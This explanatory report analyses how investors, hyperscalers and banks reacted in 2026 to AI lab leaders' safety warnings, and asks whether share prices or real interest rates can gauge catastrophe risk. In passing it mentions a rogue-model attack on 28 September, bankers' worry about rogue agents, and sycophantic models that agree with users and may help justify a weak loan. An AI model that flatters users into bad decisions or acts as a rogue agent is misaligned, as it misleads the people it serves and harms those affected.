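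Ives's prediction that others would catch up is harder to judge. In mid-October Meta gave the public access to Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) called its "first frontier model". But a company cannot build a frontier model in a month, and Meta had set its spending plans in July, so it was catching up regardless of OpenAI's short pause, which gave it very little extra time.

It is harder to establish whether any lab cut or delayed a computing contract because of safety concerns. Microsoft did not connect its late deliveries with safety. Labs keep most of their contracts private, so one could have postponed an order without announcing it. A large postponement would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's higher forecast unless other customers immediately took the chips.

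### Warnings or money?

The companies attributed the changes in their spending to supply and demand, while investors who worried about cash put pressure on them. Meta, for example, planned to move money from its loss-making virtual reality business into AI and to create a new class of stock, so that it could pay for the building programme without shrinking it.

Growth in cloud sales made the spending easier to defend. AWS revenue rose 39.3% in a year, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48%, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. A hyperscaler with customers waiting for capacity has a strong reason to keep building, even when its shareholders would like more cash now.

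The warnings had no visible effect on the hyperscalers' budgets, but nobody had imposed a limit on training by the time the companies gave their October guidance, so this does not show that pacing would be harmless to suppliers. Fitzgerald's own forecast of $1 trillion depended on there being no "serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Amazon announced its 2026 budget in February 2026. If it and the other hyperscalers keep to a similar timetable, in early 2027 they will announce the first dollar figures they have set entirely after the warnings.

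## Did banks change their plans for AI?

The large banks that discussed AI in the weeks after Amodei's essay mostly carried on as before, and Bank of America planned to double its AI budget. Their one restriction was on customers' own AI agents. Banks also lend to the companies that build data centres, and a slowdown could cost them far more as lenders than as users of AI.

### What bank executives said

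Bank of America (2026) had announced that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, would speak at a Barclays conference at 1 p.m. New York time on 14 September, which turned out to be the middle of the selloff. He said that the bank had 130 to 140 AI projects, which cost $400 million and produced a benefit of $800 million, according to Maricic (2026), a commentary in Fortune. He also said that month that the bank's AI budget would double in 2027. The bank had probably planned the increase before the essay came out, but Moynihan could easily have left it unmentioned that week.

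*BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears* (Place, 2026) reported the same day that Moynihan and Mark Wiedman, president of the regional bank PNC, had acknowledged the public's alarm and said their banks were working to control the risks. Two weeks later, banks were "still as enthusiastic as ever" about AI, according to *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it* (Place, 2026).

On JPMorgan Chase's third-quarter results call on 13 October, Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether the appearance of rogue agents would make it harder for banks to use AI agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, replied that the bank already used agents internally for useful work and would continue to, according to 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026). He described them as tools for serving customers.

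In his written statement that day, Dimon listed government deficits, inflation, high asset prices, rising interest rates and geopolitics as his worries about the economy (Sweet, 2026, *Big banks post strong Q3 profits*). The list covers AI only indirectly, since AI shares were among the high-priced assets.

### What banks were getting from AI

In October, PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) reported that some banks had begun to include AI savings in their financial plans. In November, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) added examples of daily use. The table combines these reports with the figures Maricic collected from Bank of America and JPMorgan.

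| Bank | Use or benefit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $800m benefit from $400m of spending | Bank's estimate, September 2026 |
| JPMorgan Chase | about $2bn benefit from $2bn of spending | Bank's estimate, June 2025 |
| Société Générale | up to $669m of $2.1bn in planned savings | Forecast for 2029 |
| Commerzbank | about 557m a year, apparently in dollars | Forecast from 2030 |
| Barclays | about 120,000 client emails processed a day | Current use |
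| Amalgamated Bank | about 98% less time to investigate a suspected money-laundering case | Forecast |

Amalgamated forecast that it would cut a ten-hour investigation to 12 minutes. Barclays and Amalgamated both use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said in November that its customers included the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500, a ranking of American companies by revenue. Some of those banks may have been running only small trials, so this doesn't show how heavily they relied on Claude.

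Bank of America's numbers are the most detailed. Its net gain of $400 million would be a little over 1% of its yearly profit, if the AI figures are annual and the bank kept earning $8.6 billion a quarter, as it did in the first. If the $400 million Moynihan mentioned is its whole AI budget, doubling it would use up the entire $800 million benefit unless the new projects also paid off, as the bank evidently expected.

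Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told a Fortune conference on 1 October that Erica, the bank's virtual assistant, had handled 3.6 billion transactions, and that without it the bank would need 11,000 more people to answer calls (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI in regulated industries*). That is about 5% of its workforce of roughly 210,000. He also said that financial advisers could prepare for client meetings in seconds or minutes, which had once taken days or weeks. He had earlier told investors that 18,000 of the bank's developers used coding agents, Banking Dive reported.

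Even before the warnings, banks were finding it harder to play down AI's effect on jobs. Around the turn of the year, Moynihan had said that AI was no threat to his employees' jobs. By April he was telling investors that a smaller workforce had helped Bank of America's profit, according to The Star's *Job cuts driven by AI are rising on Wall Street* (2026). On 24 September, Place (2026) reported in *BofA, seeking to extend careers, will train more apprentices* that the bank would take on 1,000 paid apprentices over two years. The bank was still hiring trainees while it spent more on AI, but 1,000 people is less than half a percent of its staff.

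All the savings figures deserve some suspicion, because nobody outside the banks can check them. When AI saves an employee an hour, the bank gains money only if it needs fewer employees or finds profitable work for that hour. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, told analysts in October 2025 that AI savings were "hard to prove". David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in January that his bank lacked the "full confidence" to publish such information.

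Maricic's team read 919 earnings calls by 60 financial companies since January 2023. Analysts asked 29 times for a dollar figure for AI's benefits and never got one. Only the rating agency S&P Global volunteered a specific figure, about $9 million a year from one tool. Maricic advises financial companies on cutting their AI costs, so he has a reason to stress how uncertain the returns are. But he expected AI to benefit most organisations eventually.

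### Where banks did draw a line

In mid-October, four of the largest American banks let their customers' AI agents view accounts but barred them from moving money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). JPMorgan blocks transfers by software that logs in with a customer's password. It also blocks screen scraping, in which a program copies information from the pages a customer would see.

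Dimon gave safety as the reason. He said he did not want thousands of rogue agents acting on customers' accounts, and that outside agents were too great a risk to both customers and the bank. He also warned that people who use such agents take on some of the liability if things go wrong.

Banks had a commercial reason too. Several companies had launched personal agents that quarter, and Barnum said bank shares had dipped a little in response. Many people leave money in accounts that pay little or no interest, which gives banks a cheap source of funds. An agent could move that money to whichever bank paid the most. On $10,000, going from no interest to 4% would earn the customer $400 a year at the original bank's expense.

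JPMorgan expected about $107 billion of net interest income in 2027 outside its trading business. Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, and it would shrink if customers moved their deposits more often. Barnum said competition for deposits was real but not new, and that the bank's branches and its customers' trust would help it keep deposits.

The ban is the clearest case of banks slowing an AI product after the warnings, but it applied only to other companies' agents. It did not stop the banks from giving more work to their own.

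### Why a bank could believe the warnings and carry on

Amodei did not ask customers to stop using current models, and Bank of America doesn't need the strongest ones for many tasks. Gopalkrishnan said the bank's software sends simple classification work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and the bank runs on its own chips. Only harder reasoning goes to models that the labs keep private. If the labs released nothing new for a year, the bank could continue almost all of this work.

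A bank's own risks from AI are also more ordinary than those Amodei described. American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* warned in June that AI errors in code, operations or customer service could be catastrophic for a large bank. Even a model that poses no danger to humanity can give a wrong answer about a mortgage or leak customers' data.

Banks have established ways to limit such errors. Bank of America reviews every AI project for 16 kinds of risk, including privacy, bias and the effect on staff. Gopalkrishnan said the bank had often decided against AI because a mobile app or a fixed rule worked better. People supervise the agents it does use, and he was in no hurry to change that because there was still "so much juice to be squeezed" from agents that assist people.

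Human supervision works less well if the supervisors trust the model too much. On 7 October, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reported warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI can reinforce bad decisions and narrow the range of opinions within a bank. A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user, so it may help a loan officer justify approving a weak loan.

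Cyberattacks are closer to Amodei's concerns, but a bank can't protect itself from them by giving up AI, because the attackers will still have it. Gopalkrishnan said on 1 October that models were getting better at finding flaws in software, so companies had to fix those flaws promptly whether or not they used AI themselves.

Competition also gave banks a reason to keep their AI plans. That spring, Barb Morgan, the technology chief of a company that supplies banks, said in City AM's *AI in banks?* that they kept asking what their competitors were doing with AI. American Banker's *'AI is our friend'* reported a March survey of 206 bankers in which a broad majority said their institutions had raised AI spending by at least 10% in a year. If one bank alone stopped using AI, it would have higher costs than its rivals, while the labs would keep nearly all their other customers and continue building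 stronger models. So even an executive who fully agreed with Amodei would have had little reason to cancel a fraud detector.

This is why the banks' behaviour is poor evidence about whether the warnings are right. Suppose that 99% of banks would keep using AI if the warnings were wrong, and 95% would if they were right. Someone who thought the warnings had a 10% chance of being right, and then saw a bank keep using AI, should lower that estimate only to about 9.6%. Banks also have no special knowledge of models that the labs haven't released.

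Continued spending is better evidence of whether AI is useful now. Bank of America has years of experience with its own systems and would lose money by expanding ones that don't work. Even this evidence is imperfect, because some banks may be spending mainly to keep up with one another.

### Banks as lenders to data centre builders

Banks help to pay for data centres mainly by making loans and underwriting bonds. A bank that makes a loan and keeps it loses money if the borrower fails to repay, which could happen many years later. When a bank underwrites a bond, it earns a fee for helping a company sell the debt to investors such as pension funds, and its own money is usually at risk only until it has sold the bonds.

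Banks' data center funding is far larger than their spending on using AI. *Inside Bank of America's $250 billion in data center funding* (Crosman, 2026) described the bank's financing programme in August, a month before the warnings. The total is 625 times the $400 million that Moynihan quoted for the bank's own AI projects, though Karen Fang, who leads the programme, said it was not only about AI.

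As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bank kept a tenth of the $250 billion, or $25 billion, as loans on its own books. If borrowers defaulted on 4% of that and the bank recovered half, it would lose $500 million, more than the net gain from its AI projects. A bank could therefore benefit from using AI and still lose money on AI overall if a sudden slowdown left data centres without tenants.

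There were signs of greater caution about lending in October, though they are hard to connect with the lab leaders' warnings. JPMorgan said on its results call that it had tightened its credit standards, which can mean charging more interest, lending a smaller share of a project's cost or demanding stronger guarantees. But the discussion was about credit in general and the effects of high interest rates. Dimon said the bank had to be ready for a 10-year government bond yield of 6%, although he wasn't predicting one. Barnum and Dimon also took a question about concentration risk from AI, the danger that many loans depend on one industry.

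If a neocloud, a power company and a property developer all depend on rent from the same AI lab, the lab's troubles could damage a bank's loans to all three at once. The bank can easily miss this danger if it looks at each loan separately. Circular financing makes the danger worse, because the company guaranteeing the rent may also depend on the lab's orders.

### What regulators and economists were worried about

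Concern about AI in the financial system was well established before September. City AM reported that governments, central banks and lenders held emergency meetings in the spring because of a new Anthropic tool that the company said might be too dangerous to release. At Jackson Hole, a yearly conference of central bankers, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to get ahead of the risks that AI poses to banks and markets, according to *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (Crosman, 2026). The article appeared on 1 September, 11 days before Amodei's essay.

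Regulators have reason to worry even if each bank manages its own AI carefully. If the largest banks rely on the same few models, one flaw could lead them all to misjudge the same loans or leave them with the same security gap. Gopalkrishnan described a similar danger from cyberattacks, saying a problem at one small bank could make people lose trust in the whole financial system.

The Federal Reserve's November stability report put banks' exposure to AI at nearly $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Exposure usually includes money that banks have promised but not yet lent, so the figure doesn't show how much they would lose in a downturn. A 5% loss on the full amount would be about $50 billion, or about ten months of JPMorgan's profits at its third-quarter rate. The banking system could probably absorb that if many banks shared it, but the same loss would be much more dangerous if a few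 weaker banks held most of the loans.

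## Why did AI stocks fall again in October and November 2026?

Lenders' worries about AI spread to stock investors in October. Over the next two months AI shares fell much further than they had on 14 September. Reporters blamed costly borrowing, shrinking cash flow, disappointing results and votes against data centres.

The falls began after the Nasdaq Composite set a record close on 6 October, according to *美股10月收官大跌* (2026), a report on the Chinese site Ifeng (凤凰网). The index's later percentage losses imply that the record was about 27,590, or 5% above the close on 14 September.

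### Eight losing days for chip shares

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index then fell for eight trading days in a row, from 7 to 16 October, and lost about 15.7%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reported that this was its longest losing streak since October 2008. The index lost an average of only about 2% a day, but the total loss was more than two and a half times the fall of 14 September.

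CoreWeave, the indebted neocloud, was at the centre of the selling. Its shares lost about 25% in five sessions, and its bonds fell until they yielded more than 15%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a new buyer pays less for the same interest payments. The US government was paying about 5.2% on its 10-year bonds that week (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff*, 2026), so investors wanted roughly ten percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave.

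At 15% interest, a new $10 billion loan costs $1.5 billion a year. A data centre built with that money makes a profit only if it earns more than $1.5 billion a year after running costs. Few projects can earn that much, and a neocloud that stops borrowing also stops ordering chips.

The chip index rose 1.6% on Monday 19 October. It needed to rise 18.6% to make up its losses. Michael James of the brokerage Rosenblatt Securities said the only change over the weekend was that no more bad news had arrived, and that shares had fallen far enough for a bounce. CoreWeave ended the day slightly lower, even though Goldman Sachs had just advised clients to buy it.

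### Third-quarter results

The next sharp fall came on 22 October, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.6%. The chip index fell nearly 6%, about as much as on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026).

Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, had reported slightly better profit and revenue than analysts expected, but its shares fell 11.8%. The midpoint of its profit forecast for the next quarter was slightly too low for investors. Xinhua reported that Lam was short of supplies, which would delay shipments, but not short of customers. The shares had risen 52.4% since January, which left "plenty of room for potential disappointment", according to AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026). This fits the view that chip shares had simply risen too far, which poorly explained the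 pattern of losses in September.

Meta fell 7% after missing profit forecasts and announcing its new class of stock. Tesla's shares had held steady at first but lost 3.1% that day, even though the company had cut its planned spending. Two-thirds of the companies in the S&P 500 rose.

The Nasdaq slipped another 0.21% on Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street closes lower to end rocky week* (2026). Alphabet later fell 13% on Thursday 29 October, its worst day on record, according to Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. It had used up more cash over the summer than in the spring. Its search advertising, which paid for its data centres, had also slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode instead of ordinary search.

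Intel's shares fell 28.6% on Friday 30 October, their steepest fall since 1974, according to Associated Press' *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). The company's latest profit had beaten expectations, but its forecast had not, because demand for personal computers was weak. The weak demand was partly due to the AI boom, because data centres had bought so much memory that its price had soared, making computers more expensive.

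The chip index fell 7.2% that day, according to *惨烈！英特尔狂泻近29%，英伟达重挫超4%* (陈 (Chen), 2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.86% and closed at 25,437.00. It fell 6.45% in October, its worst month in more than a year. CoreWeave lost 37% over the month and Nebius almost 35%.

Corporate profits were strong overall. Of the 299 S&P 500 companies that had reported by then, 82% had beaten analysts' forecasts. But investors worried about whether AI spending would ever pay for itself. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, said the AI trade was leaving its "hopes and dreams phase" and entering a "show me" phase.

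Alphabet and the chipmakers moved in opposite directions on 14 September but fell together in late October. Luria's cash-flow argument is consistent with both moves, because the news was different. This time Alphabet told investors that it would keep spending on construction with less cash coming in. That was bad for its own shareholders, and it made suppliers' shareholders wonder how long their customers could pay.

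### The elections and the worst day

On 3 November, American voters passed most of 41 local ballot measures on slowing data centre construction (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The next day, the electricity producer Vistra fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. Shares in some of the large technology companies that pay for data centres rose. Shares had split the same way in September, when the threat to construction also came from outside the companies building the data centres.

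The split lasted one day. On Thursday 5 November the chip index fell 12.25%, more than twice its loss on 14 September, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). AMD lost 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315.00, and all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 closed lower. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), Jay Hatfield, chief executive of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the selloff "a true panic" and attributed it entirely to chip shares and a possible slowdown in the AI trade.

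The Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) gave two main reasons. Investors had worried for months that expensive borrowing would slow construction, and the Democrats' victories now raised the possibility that governments would force pauses.

The rules that frightened investors concerned data centre construction and electricity, although *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) described the threat more broadly as regulation. A ban on data centres would reduce chip orders much as pacing would, but people could support it without believing that AI models are dangerous. The lab leaders' warnings may still have had an indirect effect, since voters in both parties told pollsters they were wary of AI as well as angry about their power bills.

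Tokyo had closed before the American rout, so Japanese investors first reacted on Friday 6 November. The Nikkei 225 and the Topix both fell nearly 6% in Tokyo's worst day since April 2025, and SoftBank lost almost 11%. In Seoul the Kospi fell 6%, after a drop of 8.8% during the session halted trading. These figures come from the World Socialist Web Site's *AI plunge delivers global shock* (2026), a partisan account that relied partly on the Financial Times. The Topix had risen on 14 September, but this time investors sold shares across almost the whole market.

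### Nvidia loses its chief executive

The Nasdaq Composite had recovered nearly three-quarters of its 5 November loss by Thursday 12 November, before Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia.

Huang had led the financing deals that critics call circular. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, said the deals were "now over" and called the resignation "a short-term death blow to the industry", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). HSBC cut its price target for Nvidia's shares from $360 to $170. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, rose on the day Huang left but lost 8.75% the next day, so investors did not see his departure as simply good for competitors.

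The Nasdaq Composite lost 10.8% between 12 and 20 November, even though Nvidia reported strong results in that period. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31.48%. The Nasdaq gained 6.51%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026). Such a large rise in Nvidia's shares on one manager's return makes more sense if investors thought that some of its customers could not pay for their chips without the guarantees he had arranged.

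### Were interest rates to blame?

Reporters named interest rates as a cause of almost every fall that autumn. The 10-year government yield, which closed at 4.98% during the September selloff, passed 5.30% in early October and was still close to that level during the chip index's long losing streak.

But government bond yields fell on the worst days for AI shares. On 22 October the 10-year yield dropped by more than 17 basis points, its largest one-day fall of the year, as investors sought safer investments. By the simplified share-price formula used earlier, that drop should have raised the value of a fast-growing company by about 4%, but the chip index lost nearly 6%. Yields also fell on 30 October and 5 November.

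The reports make more sense if "interest rates" means the cost of borrowing to build data centres. Lenders were demanding a premium over the government yield from companies such as CoreWeave, and it had become about twice the yield itself. This premium can rise quickly even on a day when government yields fall.

Chip shares fell by 6% to 12% on days when government bond yields were also falling, so the tiny rise in yields on 14 September is an even less convincing explanation for that day's fall in shares.

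### The November warnings

None of the wire reports on 16, 22 and 30 October and 5 November lists safety as a cause. Two new warnings in late November gave investors another chance to react to safety concerns.

On Tuesday 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. The Nasdaq Composite fell 1.48% that day, and technology shares in the S&P 500 lost nearly 3%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) attributed the losses to expected tariffs and to Nvidia, which fell 5.86% after a large gain on Monday. An Allianz strategist quoted in the article also cited data centre spending and inflation, but nobody in it mentioned safety.

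Any effect would most likely show in Anthropic's own shares. They fell below $83, the price at which the company had sold them the week before, and at least 14% below their first closing price. But CoreWeave fell almost 12% the same day and the chipmaker Analog Devices more than 17%, so Anthropic's fall was not unusual.

The S&P 500 apparently did not rise on Wednesday, the next trading day, based on Xinhua's later count of its winning streaks. Markets were closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving. By Friday's close, the Nasdaq Composite was 1.7% above its level on the day of the Axios report.

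Amodei's second essay, with its plan for legislation to slow AI progress, came out at the end of the month as AI shares were rising. The Nasdaq gained 1.45% on Monday 30 November and 1.31% on Tuesday. Anthropic rose 15.86% on the Monday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), so its shareholders showed no sign of fearing such a law. Alphabet gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its newest model among the best.

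The cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10.14% and 8.31% on 30 November. They had also risen on 14 September, but chipmakers fell that day, while on 30 November Micron and SK Hynix each rose more than 6%. If investors were thinking about AI-driven attacks, they no longer connected those attacks with lower chip orders.

### Comparing the falls

The table compares the September selloff with the later ones. Its last column shows where the Nasdaq Composite stood five trading sessions after each selloff, relative to its close before that selloff began.

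| 2026 | Main news | Type | Chip index | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq five sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Lab leaders call for pacing | Safety | −5.86% | −0.56% | Above (record close) |
| 7–16 October | Neocloud debt and high yields | Financial | −15.7% | about −5.3% | 5.9% below |
| 22 October | Results and borrowing costs | Financial | nearly −6% | −2.6% | 1.9% below |
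| 30 October | Intel's and Amazon's results | Financial | −7.2% | −2.86% | 7.1% below (after four sessions) |
| 5 November | Votes against data centres, borrowing costs | Political and financial | −12.25% | −5.5% | 1.4% below |
| 13–20 November | Huang's resignation | Financial | n/a | −10.8% | 3.5% below |
| 24 November | Axios report, Nvidia's partial reversal | Safety and financial | n/a | −1.48% | 2.5% above |
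| 30 November–1 December | Amodei's second essay | Safety | n/a | +2.8% | n/a |

The falls that coincided with financial news were larger and lasted longer. The Nasdaq recovered from the September selloff within five sessions, but eight weeks after its October record it had still not returned to that level.

The September fall was also much narrower than the later ones. The chip index lost about ten times as much as the Nasdaq on 14 September, but only two to three times as much on 22 October, 30 October and 5 November. In September, talk of a slower pace led investors to move money from some technology companies to others, whereas in October and November they sold technology shares in general because they doubted that anyone could pay for the data centres.

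There is too little evidence to conclude that investors care little about safety, because only one safety warning clearly coincided with a sharp fall in chip shares. The table gives chip index figures for four single days, and the September fall is the smallest, slightly smaller than the one on 22 October. Even if the type of news made no difference, the one safety case would have a one-in-four chance of being the smallest. The rogue-model attack that unsettled investors on 28 September adds little evidence, because it coincided with news of the war with Iran.

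The safety warnings also became less surprising. By late November investors had known for ten weeks that the lab leaders were worried, and they had seen the hyperscalers keep their budgets. A repeated warning should move prices less than a new one, even if investors take it just as seriously. The latest warning also came after stocks had fallen a long way and many of the most nervous shareholders had probably sold.

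The choice of dates also biases the table towards financial causes. Most of these episodes are included because prices fell, and reporters then looked for a reason. Plenty of other financial news did little damage to stock prices. For example, the Nasdaq lost less than 0.1% on 16 September, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

How quickly shares recover from a selloff depends heavily on the news that follows. In the week after the September selloff, falling bond yields and excitement about Meta's new agent helped AI shares. They fell again on 22 October, just before Alphabet and Intel reported their results. If those results had arrived in mid-September, investors might have remembered the lab leaders' warnings as the start of a long decline.

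### Prices in early December

AI shares rose again at the start of December. AMD gained 8.4% on 1 December after the driverless-car company Waymo chose its processors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite slipped to 24,689.01 on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

That was 5.7% below the close of 26,186.41 on 14 September. The index had already fallen back below its September level by 16 October, when it closed at 26,140.03, and on 20 November it was 13.6% below. Someone who sold technology shares at the close on 14 September would have been worse off than someone who held them for most of the next five weeks, but better off by November.

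On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.37%. Nvidia lost 7.81% and AMD 8.02%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). US lawmakers had questioned Huang the day before about advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. An hour before the close, Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that weak jobs data had pushed government bond yields down again and that more companies in the S&P 500 were rising than falling.

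The other bad news was a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's own target. SoftBank's shares, which had been up 15% in Tokyo that day, closed down 7%. The rate had been roughly the same at the end of September, so if both figures are right, OpenAI's sales had barely grown in two months. Burry's claim that growth was slowing, which had fitted OpenAI badly when he made it, fitted much better by December.

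## Can share prices measure the risk of an AI catastrophe?

The Nasdaq Composite lost 0.56% on 14 September, after Amodei's warning, and 5.5% on 5 November, when investors were worried about data centre votes and borrowing costs. Share prices depend on expected profits and interest rates as well as on danger, so the size of these falls does not show how likely investors thought a catastrophe was. A one-day change also reflects only what investors learned that day, and some of the most alarming estimates were already public. Several days before the selloff, Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

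### Why few people trade on extinction

An investor who expects a company to fail can profit by selling its shares short, but nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Moving money from shares into cash or government bonds would not help, because those would become worthless too. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) made this point when Anthropic listed its shares, saying that nobody can "buy out of the downside". The prospectus's warning gave even buyers who believed it little reason to avoid the shares, since staying out would not have made them safer.

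Two trades could pay off before a disaster. An investor could sell shares, hoping other investors will become frightened later, or take out a long loan and spend the money now. Both are risky, because other investors may never become frightened, and someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance of having to repay the loan.

Two days before the essay, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. Investors survive such failures and can profit from predicting them, so share prices can reflect the risk. The same is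 true of the internet takeover that Amodei described.

Fear of extinction could even raise some share prices. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that if AI is so dangerous, companies and governments will have to spend on AI to defend themselves.

### How the risk would enter a share price

The danger could still lower share prices if people preferred to spend their money now rather than buy an asset that might never pay them. The simplified formula used earlier for interest rates needs one extra term:

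price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate + yearly chance of catastrophe − growth rate)

The discount rate is the return investors require when they ignore the catastrophe. With the earlier example's $1 dividend, 9% discount rate and 5% growth, the gap between the two rates is 4 percentage points and the share is worth $25. A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe wiping out the company widens the gap to 5 points and lowers the price to $20, a fall of one-fifth.

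A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 9.6% over a decade, close to Hubinger's figure. The formula assumes that the risk never ends. If it ended after ten years, the share would lose only about 8% of its value, because survivors' later dividends would no longer face that risk.

Faster growth from AI can hide the effect completely.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Dividend growth | Gap | Share price | Change |
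|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 4% | $25.00 | n/a |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | $20.00 | −20% |
| 1% | 6% | 4% | $25.00 | 0% |
| 1% | 7% | 3% | $33.33 | +33% |
| 0% | 4% | 5% | $20.00 | −20% |

Share prices could therefore rise by a third while investors believed that AI had a 1% chance of destroying everything each year. They could also fall by a fifth without any danger if investors expected growth to be one percentage point slower, so nobody can identify the cause of a price change from the price alone.

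On 14 September the S&P 500 fell 0.48%. By this formula, a rise of about 0.02 percentage points in the yearly risk, or one chance in 5,000, could cause that fall. A cut of the same size in expected growth would have the same effect.

### Why interest rates might be a better gauge

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed watching long-term real interest rates instead of share prices. Real interest rates are interest rates minus expected inflation, and investors can observe them directly in the yields of inflation-linked government bonds.

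The argument is that someone who expects AI to make everyone much richer has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. Rapid growth and extinction risk therefore both push real interest rates up, whereas they can push share prices in opposite directions.

A standard equation, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

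real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption ÷ σ)

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. Sigma (σ) measures how readily they shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change. With impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and σ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the benchmark the three economists use for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. A yearly chance of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1% chance adds about one percentage point to the rate.

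The rule also complicates the share example, which kept the discount rate fixed when growth rose. If σ is 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises the discount rate by one point, and the share price does not change. If σ is lower, faster growth reduces the price. Economists disagree about the value of σ, so they cannot be sure that an AI boom would raise share prices in general.

Chow and colleagues add that the company developing transformative AI might not be listed, or that a government might seize its profits. In September, some investors feared a milder form of government intervention. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute the other shareholders.

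### The evidence on interest rates

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that pattern held far outside the range of the data, growth of 30% would add about 15 points. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

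Most of the evidence on mortality concerns individuals. People in Malawi saved more and invested more in education when a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But the argument is about dangers to a whole population, and the three economists found little research on those.

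Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when long-term real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the US 30-year real rate had reached 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thought this meant investors were not confidently forecasting 30% growth, though they could be expecting a smaller acceleration.

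The argument is much weaker for extinction risk. According to Shontell, Amodei has put the probability of doom as high as 25%. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is a little under 1% a year, which would add less than one percentage point to the 30-year rate. Halperin said that long-term rates had risen by more than three points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. A rise of less than one point could easily go unnoticed among such changes. Real rates could rule out near-certain doom within a few years, but not the risks that lab leaders describe.

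### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Interest rates can rise for reasons other than people saving less. Halperin accepts that AI companies are probably already pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centres. A Reuters columnist made a similar argument in 2026 about AI shares and long-term bond yields rising together, and also blamed inflation caused by expensive oil.

Faster growth may also not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods that people badly want, they may keep saving to buy them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop growth from raising rates, but extinction risk would still raise them.

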